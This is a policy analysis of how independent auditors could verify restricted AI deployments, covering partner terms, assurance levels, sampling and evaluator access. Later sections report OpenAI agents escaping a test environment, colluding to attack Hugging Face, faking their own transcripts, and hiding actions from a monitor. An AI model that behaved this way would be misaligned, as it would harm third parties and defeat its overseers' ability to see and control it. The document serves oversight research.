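A customer must notify OpenAI immediately if it learns of or reasonably suspects unauthorised use, or if someone uses the model for an unapproved purpose. But the terms do not require OpenAI to tell anyone else, so the other banks in the programme and the public might never learn of a stolen login at one bank.

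The customer must also indemnify OpenAI, which means covering what OpenAI has to pay third parties when someone uses the credentials in breach of the terms. The liability limits in OpenAI's main services agreement do not apply. If an employee of a security firm used the firm's access to break into a retailer, and the retailer won $20 million from OpenAI, the firm could owe the full amount even if the main agreement capped the firm's liability far lower.

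This gives customers a strong reason to guard their logins, but it could also discourage them from reporting trouble. The security firm in the example would have to notify OpenAI at once, and its notice would be evidence against it. Failing to notify would be another breach, so a well-advised firm would probably report anything it thought OpenAI would discover anyway. Customers are most tempted to stay quiet about incidents that OpenAI is unlikely to detect itself. OpenAI could reduce this temptation by promising to waive or limit the indemnity for customers who report promptly.

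OpenAI sets different terms for government users, and exempts a government body from the indemnity if the law bars it from agreeing to one. Under these terms, access must support an approved government mission, a government environment or protected infrastructure that a government has validated. The terms rule out offensive operations and general corporate security work, but they let contractors, defence companies and cybersecurity vendors use the model to support the approved work. "Government access" may therefore include many people who do not work for a government, so anyone counting users should ask for separate figures on these companies.

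The addendum gives OpenAI no express right to inspect a customer's premises or systems, but OpenAI has considerable leverage because it can demand more documents or assurances and cut off a customer that refuses. Customers who reach the models through Amazon Bedrock sign a different main agreement, so an auditor cannot assume that the same conditions apply to every customer.

### What outsiders should know about partners

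Much of what would help the public judge these arrangements can be published in summary, with the details going to an auditor or regulator.

| Subject | What the public should learn | What an auditor or regulator should see | What the companies have disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | Names where partners agree; otherwise sector, country and level of access | The full list | Anthropic named 11 outside launch partners but not the 150 or so organisations it added in June; OpenAI names some public bodies |
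| Security requirements | The minimum that every partner must meet | Each partner's results and any exceptions | Anthropic says it has requirements; OpenAI publishes some login rules |
| Audit rights | Whether anyone may inspect a partner, and how many inspections took place | The inspection reports | OpenAI may demand documents and assurances |
| Subcontractors | How many have access, and for what work | Their names and permissions | Anthropic says it uses a small number of vendors |
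| Incident duties | Who must tell whom, and how fast | The incident reports | OpenAI requires immediate notice from customers |
| Financial ties | Credits, donations, investments and major contracts | The exact terms | Anthropic publishes totals for credits and donations |

Partners' financial ties to Anthropic matter because Anthropic supports its claims about Mythos with their bug counts and testimonials, and outsiders have few other sources. If the first 50 or so partners had shared Anthropic's full $100 million in credits equally, each would have received about $2 million of free use. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were launch partners and also host the model for paying customers. Amazon and Google have also invested in Anthropic.

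A partner that depends on free credits has a reason to keep quiet about a disappointing result or a lapse in security. This doesn't make the partners' reports false, and Mozilla's 271 patches are in a browser whose source code anyone can read. Readers could allow for this incentive if they knew which partners received credits and roughly how much. Anthropic could disclose the amounts in broad bands, which would not expose a partner's spending to its competitors.

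### The partners' case for anonymity

Being named on a public list of partners is riskier for a small water company than for Apple or Microsoft, which attackers already target constantly. Partners may also worry that customers will take their participation as a sign that their software is insecure, or will demand details of flaws Mythos found that haven't been patched yet.

Keeping partners' names secret protects them imperfectly, though. The group that got into Mythos Preview in April reportedly came in through a contractor and didn't need a partner list. Some names from the June expansion reached the press anyway. Partners also name themselves when it suits them. In Anthropic's September post on Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the financial technology company FIS praised the new system and mentioned that it was testing Anthropic's models through Glasswing. FIS may have judged correctly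 that it could handle the extra attention. Its example suggests that keeping everyone in the June group anonymous protects some companies that don't need it.

Anonymity also keeps useful information from people outside the programme. A hospital that buys software from an unnamed partner does not know to ask whether the supplier has used Mythos to check it. A researcher cannot see that a partner suffered a serious breach the month before it got access, and a journalist cannot check whether an investor in the developer was among the first to get access.

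A reasonable rule would be for the developer to publish a partner's name unless the partner gives a specific reason not to, and to let an auditor see that reason. A power company that has already received threats would qualify for an exemption, but a software vendor that just dislikes questions from customers would not. The exemption could lapse after a year unless the partner renewed it, and while it lasted the developer would publish the partner's sector and level of access. If even those details would identify one of the smallest operators, the developer could merge several sectors into one entry.

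## What an independent auditor needs to see

An auditor who has the full partner list, the contracts and the inspection reports can test claims that the public has to take on trust. How confident she can be in her conclusions depends on what else she sees, how much time she has, and how much she must accept on the developer's word. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use these differences to sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

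### The four AI Assurance Levels

| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Confidence claimed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | One system, which she can test with its safety filters on or off; an organisation chart; some internal documents | Most of what the company states | Limited: no glaring problems in the system she examined |
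| AAL-2 | Months at least; $1 million or more | Some of the models' internal workings; samples of logs; decision records; past incidents; staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not deceiving her | Moderate: she relies mainly on evidence she gathered herself |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any system, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | High: the conclusion is very likely true |
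| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | That nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks | Very high: the conclusion holds even if the company is trying to cheat |

The cost figures are loose estimates. Brundage and colleagues called AAL-1 the peak of practice in January 2026 and recommended it as a minimum for all developers of advanced AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible, though they thought AAL-3 might become so in early 2027 if significant investment began soon. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain from more auditing, but they openly state what each level would miss.

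For a restricted deployment, the step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most. At AAL-1 the auditor relies heavily on attestations, formal statements by the developer that something is true. If the developer attests that 200 organisations have access, the auditor reports that number and its source. At AAL-2 she asks for the account lists and counts the organisations herself. An AAL-2 audit should also find gaps between written policy and daily practice in the areas she samples, but it can miss problems elsewhere and long-running concealment.

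Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can be accurate about the system examined and still mislead readers about the company. A developer runs many versions of its models, including previews for partners, and the riskiest may not be the one the auditor tested. For example, an auditor who spent three weeks on Fable would learn very little about what vetted customers can do with Mythos. Small changes can also make a finding out of date. Because Fable and Mythos share the same weights, a mistaken change to one permission could give ordinary subscribers the looser settings the day after the auditor signed her report. The auditor should therefore state in her report which configuration she checked, on what dates, and which changes would invalidate her conclusions.

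### The level each claim needs

Brundage and colleagues designed the levels for audits of a developer's overall safety and security. Their definitions imply roughly the following minimum for each of the five claims about a restricted deployment.

| Claim | Lowest level that could support it | What the auditor might conclude | What would stay open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer admits the right users | AAL-2 | The developer followed its policy in the files she sampled | Whether the policy is fair; the files she did not read |
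| Nobody else can get in | AAL-3 | She matched every account that used the model that year to an approval | Stolen logins that look normal; thefts that left no trace |
| Users keep to the approved purpose | AAL-2, with the partners' help | The sampled partners had permission for the attacks they simulated | Partners that refused to help; sessions nobody kept |
| The developer detects misuse and ends it | AAL-2 | The developer caught most of the test cases she planted and dealt with sampled alerts on time | Kinds of misuse she did not think to plant |
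| The benefit justifies the restriction | None | The published counts of vulnerabilities are accurate | Whether other defenders should have had the model too |

An AAL-1 audit is too weak for the first four claims, because the auditor would be repeating the developer's account of who has access. It could still provide some evidence. In three weeks, a good team could try to get Mythos-level hacking help from an ordinary Fable account and find out whether the restricted model is as capable as the developer says.

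The claim that nobody else can get in needs a higher level because it covers every account and every day. An AAL-2 auditor could truthfully report that she found no unapproved accounts on the lists she compared on 14 May. That would be useful, but it would still be true if an intruder got in on 15 May. Even an AAL-3 auditor assumes that the monitoring works. Only AAL-4 would adequately address concerns that a foreign intelligence service has compromised the monitoring or that the developer is hiding a breach.

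An auditor cannot establish whether users keep to the approved purpose just by getting more access to the developer, because the customers hold the proof that a use was permitted. OpenAI's published terms give it no express right to inspect its customers, so even an auditor with complete access to OpenAI might be unable to visit the customer she was checking.

An auditor can check the figures used to argue about whether the restriction is justified, though no audit can decide that question by itself. For instance, she could take 100 of the vulnerabilities that Glasswing partners reported and count how many were real, how many were duplicates, and how many now have a patch.

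### Records the auditor would use

| Record | Claim it tests | What the auditor does with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Admission files, including refusals | The right users get in | Decides a sample of applications again from the same documents and compares her answers with the developer's |
| Account lists from the developer, the cloud hosts and the partners | Nobody else gets in | Matches each account to an approval and to a person who still works there |
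| Access logs | Nobody else gets in; users keep to their purpose | Looks for accounts without an approval and for work that does not fit the declared use |
| Withdrawal records | Misuse ends | Searches the logs for any use after the date on which access should have stopped |
| Alerts and their handling | The developer detects misuse | Times the response and judges again some alerts that staff closed as harmless |
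| Partner contracts | Users keep to their purpose; nobody else gets in | Checks who may share access, who must report a failure, and who may inspect the partner |
| Incident reports | Nobody else gets in; the developer detects misuse | Compares the date of each failure with the date of its discovery, and looks for the same cause elsewhere |
| Staff interviews | All four of these claims | Asks how staff treat exceptions and checks their answers against the files |

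To check the benefits, she would also need the partners' vulnerability reports and the patches that followed.

To find users who have no admission file, the auditor has to start from the logs and match each account to an approval. If she starts from the admission files and checks that each approved organisation has an account, she will never find these users. Suppose that 1,240 accounts used the model in May and 1,236 of them match an approval. Of the other four, two belong to companies that changed their names, one belongs to a contractor whose approval is in a different database, and one belongs to someone who left a partner organisation in March. The first three are the result of poor record-keeping, but the fourth is an access failure. A review of the admission files would have missed it because the partner's file was in order.

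The auditor should also run the searches herself, or watch the developer's staff run them. An extract the developer prepared beforehand might leave out a whole database, by accident or on purpose, and she could not tell from the extract that anything was missing.

Old conversations are harder to audit because Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for only 30 days by default. An auditor who arrived in December could not read ordinary sessions from June. She could still use other records to learn who had logged in, if Anthropic kept them longer, but not what those users asked the model to do. To audit a full year of customer use, she would have to draw a small sample each month from the start of the year. Otherwise, Anthropic would have to preserve a random sample for her, and customers would need to agree to that.

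The auditor can see from alerts how staff responded to the misuse that the detector caught. To estimate how much it missed, she could read sessions that raised no alert, but misuse is rare. In the earlier example of 200 cases of misuse in a million monthly sessions, a random thousand would contain 0.2 cases on average, so she would probably find none. It is quicker to have a tester with an approved account act out forbidden uses, without the monitoring staff knowing, and count how many the staff catch. If they catch 18 out of 20, the measured rate is 90%, although with so few cases the true rate for misuse of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The result also depends on how inventive the tester was.

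Auditors can learn about unwritten practices through interviews. At AAL-2, Brundage and colleagues would have auditors talk to staff across the company to learn how they make decisions in practice. For example, a reviewer might explain that when applications pile up, her team approves existing customers first and checks their documents later. The auditor would then have a reason to look at the files from the busiest week.

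### How many partners to inspect

Developers can hand over their own records, but somebody may still have to visit the partners, since a partner's administrators decide which employees get a login. Visits are expensive, so the auditor will want to inspect a sample. Suppose that there are N partners, that k of them are deficient (for example, they leave former employees' logins open), and that she picks n at random. The chance that she misses every deficient partner is

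C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The bottom of the fraction counts all the samples she could draw, and the top counts those with no deficient partner in them. With five partners, one of them deficient, and two visits, she could draw ten different pairs. Six of these leave out the deficient partner, so she misses it 60% of the time.

If ten of 200 partners are deficient, an auditor who inspects 51 partners at random, about a quarter of the total, has a 4.9% chance of missing all ten. With fewer deficient partners, the chance of missing them all is higher.

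| Deficient partners out of 200 | Chance that 51 inspections find at least one | Inspections needed for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 95.1% | 51 |
| 5 | 77.4% | 90 |
| 2 | 44.6% | 155 |
| 1 | 25.5% | 190 |

If only one of the 200 partners is deficient, inspecting 51 gives about a one-in-four chance of finding it, and a 95% chance requires inspecting 190. These figures also assume that an inspector who visits a deficient partner always notices the fault. If she notices it 80% of the time, 51 visits give about a 20% chance of finding the deficient partner, and visiting all 200 gives only an 80% chance.

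A clean sample of 51 is therefore good evidence that fewer than ten of the 200 partners are deficient. A failure rate below 5% suggests that partners generally follow the developer's rules, but it doesn't show that outsiders can't get in, because an intruder needs only one weak partner and can look for it. Even if each partner had just a 1% chance of letting somebody in during a year, independently of the rest, there would be about an 87% chance that at least one of the 200 did.

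The auditor should therefore avoid sampling wherever a computer can check everyone. Matching all accounts to approvals, or confirming that every user has registered a security key, takes little more effort for 200 partners than for 51. Visits can then concentrate on what does not appear in the developer's systems, such as whether ten analysts share one login. She might visit the partners with the most users or a recent breach first, and pick the rest at random. She would learn little about the other partners if she visited only those that looked risky, and even less if the developer chose which ones she visited. Under AAL-2, the auditor assumes that sampled areas are representative, and only random selection gives her a good reason to do so.

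Some partner will probably fail eventually, so the auditor also needs to know how much damage one failure would do. She can test this centrally by taking over one partner's login, with that partner's consent, and seeing what she can do before the developer notices. If the developer cuts her off within an hour, a weak partner is a manageable problem.

A sample also cannot include anyone missing from the list it was drawn from. An auditor who picked names from the list of Glasswing partners in April, for example, could not have selected the contractor through which outsiders reportedly reached Mythos Preview. Before drawing a sample, she has to use the logs to establish who can reach the model.

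### Access to the model itself

Most of the records in an audit of an access programme concern people and accounts, but some questions an auditor may ask involve testing the model, such as whether the screening on the public version works or whether the model is dangerous enough to restrict. Evaluators who do this testing often complain that they get too little access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides the complaint into too little access to the model, too little information about it, and too little time.

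They describe three access levels. At AL1, evaluators can question the model but get minimal information about how it works. At AL2, they also see some of its internal calculations and get substantial documentation. At AL3, they get full access to its internals and comprehensive documentation. These levels are easy to confuse with the AALs, or assurance levels, which describe both what the evaluator receives and how far a reader can rely on the conclusion.

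Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. But outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 got about a week. Charnock and colleagues argue that with three weeks or less, evaluators can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

The scheme is useful for judging safeguards. A developer that discloses the minimum gives evaluators a list of its protections. With more disclosure, evaluators learn the score at which a filter blocks a request and how often it errs, and with the most they can test the filter separately from the model. An auditor who knows the threshold can write requests that fall just below it, as a customer trying to get past the filter would. But the scheme covers only training data, deployment settings, the developer's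 own test results and safety measures. It doesn't include records of who uses the model, so an evaluator with AL3 access to Mythos might not know who any of its customers are.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) ran an experiment to estimate how much an audit improves when the auditor has deeper access to the model. They simulated an auditor with a "probe", a small neural network trained to answer an audit question from whatever information it received. They varied the probe's level of access to the model, the number of queries or examples it received, and its size, which represented the auditor's computing power. They ran each combination 64 times.

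Access ranged from the model's answer alone, to the probabilities behind the answer, to the model's hidden layers, which are the successive stages of calculation between input and output. For the second and third tasks, a score of 0.5 means the probe did no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means it always ranked a dishonest answer as more suspicious than an honest one.

| Audit task | Models audited | What helped most | Where more access stopped helping |
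| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and a larger probe, each of which cut the error by up to 0.10 | Almost from the start: access cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Detect whether the developer reported the model's answer to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Access, which raised the average score from 0.50 to about 0.7 | The middle hidden layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added another 0.05 |
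| Detect lies in a language model's replies | Four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | The hidden layer nearest the output, which added 0.13 on average | After that layer, each further one added 0.01 or less |

To detect a gap between two averages, an auditor mainly needs more answers, because the gap is visible in the answers themselves. In the second task, the simulated developer picked a false answer that looked plausible, and a probe given only answers scored 0.50 no matter how many it had. In the third, access and data could partly replace each other. With 3,000 transcripts and no access to the hidden layers, the probes scored 0.90, slightly less than the 0.92 they reached with 100 transcripts and access to one layer. With 3,000 transcripts and access to one layer, they scored 0.98.

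More access did not fix the probes' weakness on kinds of lies they had not trained on. Probes with full access and the most data averaged 0.99 on the kind they had trained on and 0.67 on other kinds. On one kind, where a model under pressure changes its usual answer, the probes for two of the models did no better than chance. More training data often made results on unfamiliar kinds slightly worse, probably because the probes learned details specific to the lies in their training data.

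Goyal and colleagues tested audits of models, not of access programmes, so their results do not show how many admission files an auditor should read. The first two tasks used tiny models with five inputs, and the researchers point out that other methods might do better than their probes with the same resources. The study is still a good reason to doubt that one level of access suits every audit. The second task resembles a problem in auditing access. An auditor who gets only the developer's monthly summaries of who used the model cannot check them by asking for more summaries, and needs access to the system that produced them.

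Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that testing a model's behaviour cannot verify some safety claims. They accept that such tests can show that a model has a capability, or measure its bias, but argue that they cannot show the absence of a hidden goal, because a model that conceals the goal during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one. They call a safety claim "fragile", even if it is true, when no independent party can reproduce the check or when the evidence is of the wrong kind to support it.

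This is a position paper, and its survey of 21 laws, guidelines and other governance documents is less solid than its logic, because Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 against the original text. The logic applies well to restricted deployments. Tests can show that Mythos finds and exploits unknown flaws, but not that Fable has no jailbreak that would give the public the same help. An intruder who uses a real employee's login at ordinary hours for ordinary-looking work leaves the same log as the employee would. An auditor who finds nothing wrong should therefore report that she found no unauthorised use, not that there was none, and describe where she looked.

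To get past this limit, Seth and Sankarapu want developers to supply evidence from inside the model as well, including a probe that scores at least 0.95 in detecting the relevant property. The lie-detection results suggest caution, since Goyal and colleagues' probes easily passed 0.95 on familiar lies but failed badly on unfamiliar ones. Seth and Sankarapu partly anticipate the problem by asking for tests on examples the probe has not seen and for two further kinds of internal evidence. But unseen examples of a familiar kind of lie would not reveal the weakness, so somebody would have to test the probe on kinds of lie its makers had not considered.

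### The risks that auditors bring

Giving an auditor access to a model adds one more outsider who could expose it. In 2023, Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and the complete model soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses this case to illustrate accidental exposure. The report, written for RUSI, a British defence and security institute, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including some from AI developers. Google supported the project, so developers' worries about outside access were unlikely to be overlooked.

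The report's Access–Risk Matrix lists the kinds of access an evaluator might have and rates how much each contributes to particular dangers, such as theft of the model, removal of its safeguards, or misuse of the evaluator's login. A "high" rating means the attack would be much harder without that access. Permission to alter the model's internals ranks as the most dangerous overall, while permission to query the model and access to evaluation data and results are among the least dangerous. The ratings draw on published research, known incidents and expert opinion, and Hurel and colleagues describe them as indicative.

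The ratings in the matrix are reassuring about audits of access programmes, because the auditor does not need to alter the model. She can answer most of her questions from files and logs, and the rest by using the model as a customer would. However, her working papers are similar to evaluation results, and the matrix gives access to those a low rating overall but a high one for accidental exposure. Notes that list 200 partners and mark the 12 that share logins would be more useful to a criminal than anything a single partner holds.

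Most of the precautions in the report are ordinary security practice. The developer assesses the evaluator's own security before granting her access. The evaluator uses a hardware security key, the developer logs and reviews her sessions, and her account expires automatically on an agreed date. The developer also follows a checklist when she leaves, which is easy to neglect. An account that still works six months after the audit is the kind of fault an audit is meant to find, so the next auditor should check whether her predecessor's login still works.

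Brundage and colleagues suggest dividing the work so that no one person sees everything. One team could read the admission files and partner contracts, while another could test the detectors, knowing their thresholds but not the customers' names. Auditors could read the most sensitive documents on the developer's computers at its offices. That makes leaks less likely but gives the developer more control over what the auditors see and for how long. After OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, only one outside team investigated. According to Goyal and colleagues, the team's three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could not query the main model involved.

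## Who decides what an auditor may publish

Those three researchers could not publish everything they learned, because OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Technology companies commonly insist on this right, since an auditor may see customer lists, detection rules and trade secrets. The public then reads a shortened report, and can't judge how much to trust a finding of no problems without knowing who could cut material and on what grounds.

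Suppose that auditors examine 100 developers, 20 of which have a serious fault in their access controls, and find 16 of the faults. If the auditors publish everything, 84 developers get a clean report, and four of those (about 5%) have a fault. Now suppose that developers may delete findings without leaving a trace, and that they delete 12 of the 16. Then 96 developers get a clean report, and 16 of those (about 17%) have a fault. Before reading any report, the public would put the chance of a fault at 20%. A clean report lowers that estimate to about 5% if auditors publish everything, but only to about 17% if developers can delete findings, even though the wording may be identical in both cases.

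If the 12 altered reports had to carry a note that the developer had removed a finding, readers could set them aside and rely on the other 84 clean reports as much as before.

Staufer and colleagues have proposed a standard form for this information, the "audit card". It would accompany an audit's results and state the audit's scope, the auditor's independence and, as Goyal and colleagues note, the level and type of access the auditor had. This would make it harder to mistake a narrow audit for a broad one.

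### The METR and Redwood investigation

METR is a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, and Redwood Research is an AI safety research organisation. They investigated an incident in July, when OpenAI was testing agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) on hacking exercises. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in enough detail to fill in an audit card.

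| Item | Terms of the investigation |
| --- | --- |
| Investigators | Two METR staff and one Redwood researcher on contract to METR |
| Time | Six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August |
| Questions | Seven, agreed in advance; six resembled questions METR had proposed and OpenAI added the other |
| Period | 26 June to 13 July; OpenAI chose the dates |
| Out of scope | How well the safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs |
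| Data | About 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files; no direct access to OpenAI's systems |
| Staff | Conversations in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Money | No payment, but about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact non-public information; METR could always describe the scope and terms in outline |

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had asked for outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. At OpenAI, however, the team could run GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, but not the unreleased model behind nearly all the others. OpenAI said its own researchers had also lost access to that model. The agreed questions did not cover how training had produced the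 behaviour.

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, and it supplied the most useful data, the full record of the agents' message board, late on the second day. In its draft of 1 August, the team warned that it could not support confident conclusions. Two days later, METR asked for a much broader set of transcripts but offered to go ahead without them if it could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted the offer because collecting everything would have taken much longer.

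During the second visit, the team tested how complete its data was. It took a random sample of messages, picked out the 15 about the attack, and looked for the agents that had written them. It found three. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the team's data covered about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then invited the researchers back and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. With these, they traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that produced them. They also learned that some agents had successfully faked parts of their own transcripts, which a report written after the first visit would have missed.

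An auditor of access arrangements could use the same test to check whether the logs a developer gave her are complete. She would take a sample of actions from a separate record, such as a cloud host's billing data, and look for each one in the logs.

OpenAI also supplied the team's main tool, GPT-5.6 Sol, which analysed most of the text because there was far too much for three people to read. METR acknowledged that this model had taken part in the incident, that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and that the team might not have noticed if it lied.

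Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, criticised the scope, telling the New York Times that the investigation covered a small part of what happened and "arguably not even the most important parts" (carried by The Indian Express as *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*). After 13 July, where the investigation's scope ended, agents went on to compromise OpenAI's own infrastructure, which he thinks is better evidence of how serious the incident was. OpenAI's reason for the end date was that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened that day. That is a fair limit for a report on the attack, but not for one on whether OpenAI had its agents under control. OpenAI covered the longer period in its own report, published on the same day as METR's, but METR had not seen that report beforehand or checked its claims.

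METR was open about the redactions in its report. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' written reasoning, but OpenAI allowed METR to quote 30 in the public one, so METR paraphrased others and marked each paraphrase with curly braces. It also noted several other removals where they occurred. METR stated on the report's first page that, apart from these, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

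In a footnote, the researchers acknowledged that METR depends on good relationships with developers, and that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. They wrote that this pressure had affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting, although they stood by their conclusions. A redaction notice would not reveal this effect, because OpenAI has no need to delete a sentence that the researchers have already softened. The pressure would be weaker if the developer had committed to several audits in advance, or if someone else chose the auditor.

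METR and Redwood worked under stricter terms in another review at OpenAI that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, a researcher from each tested the system that monitors OpenAI's own agents. Among other flaws, they found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future.

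### The September pledges and the October talks

Earlier in 2026, METR wrote a private report for each company participating in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer's premises or systems for weeks or months. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged on 12 September to do the same and to give evaluators "employee-like access". Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

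OpenAI set out its principles for assessors on 22 September. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company wants assessors to test safety claims, which it defines as specific assertions about a model that can be checked against evidence. Under these principles, developers would have time to fix a problem before the assessor published it, and could request redactions. The word "request" leaves it unclear who decides when the assessor disagrees about a redaction.

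The same month, evaluators published their own minimum conditions in an open letter: independent control of findings, broad access, and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

Both companies were more restrictive in negotiations than in their pledges. Reuters reported in October, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October both had sought strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish. They feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One source said the companies were also discussing whether to bar evaluators from working at two developers at once and whether to have employees watch them at work. By 8 October, Anthropic had reportedly softened its position with some evaluators.

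Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models operate. OpenAI said that it did not want approval over the full text, that it normally redacts confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. The assurance about disclosing redactions did not apply to METR and Redwood's summary of the monitoring review, published later that month.

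Anthropic's rule that it must approve reports by new firms goes further than its reason for the rule requires. A firm that doesn't know the company may well publish a secret by accident, but Anthropic could prevent that with a right to redact. A right to approve the whole report also lets it block a conclusion it dislikes. The rule could matter soon, because Anthropic has named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. At the time, the two companies were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only "if people can trust what they report". If Faculty counts as a new firm, readers of its first report would need to know whether Anthropic had approved the text.

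### The dismissed OpenAI researchers

An auditor also depends on what staff feel free to tell her. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quoting the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI added that the misconduct went beyond this and that it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns.

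The researchers dispute this. In their open letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time". Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports their claim that they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any intellectual property. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he also worried the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut off METR. OpenAI said it remained committed to outside evaluators, and it signed a new agreement with METR in November.

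The public statements don't settle whose account is right. If the three dismissed employees broke a clear rule, their colleagues may still be unsure how it applies to them, and if they didn't, their colleagues have reason to fear the same treatment. Either way, a cautious engineer will tell an auditor as little as possible. An audit agreement could reduce this problem by stating in writing what staff may discuss and promising that the developer won't punish honest answers within those limits.

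### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations for what it called the first phase of embedded assessments. It linked them to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed in September.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms made public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
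| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards success at tasks; later, OpenAI's monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Access to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

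Apollo has explained its terms in the most detail. They limit Apollo to agreed claims, particular models and set periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays TechCrunch.

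OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. If any other employee approaches an assessor, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with something embarrassing to report would therefore have to do so with OpenAI's knowledge.

Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. Apollo could publish this if OpenAI attested to it or if Apollo found the gap in the logs. If OpenAI declined and the logs were missing, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had refused to attest and how the refusal limited Apollo's conclusions.

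The redaction terms follow the same pattern. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo said that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to describe the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the pilot. The right lets Apollo tell the public about a dispute, but Apollo's summary of these rights doesn't mention anyone outside the two organisations who could settle one.

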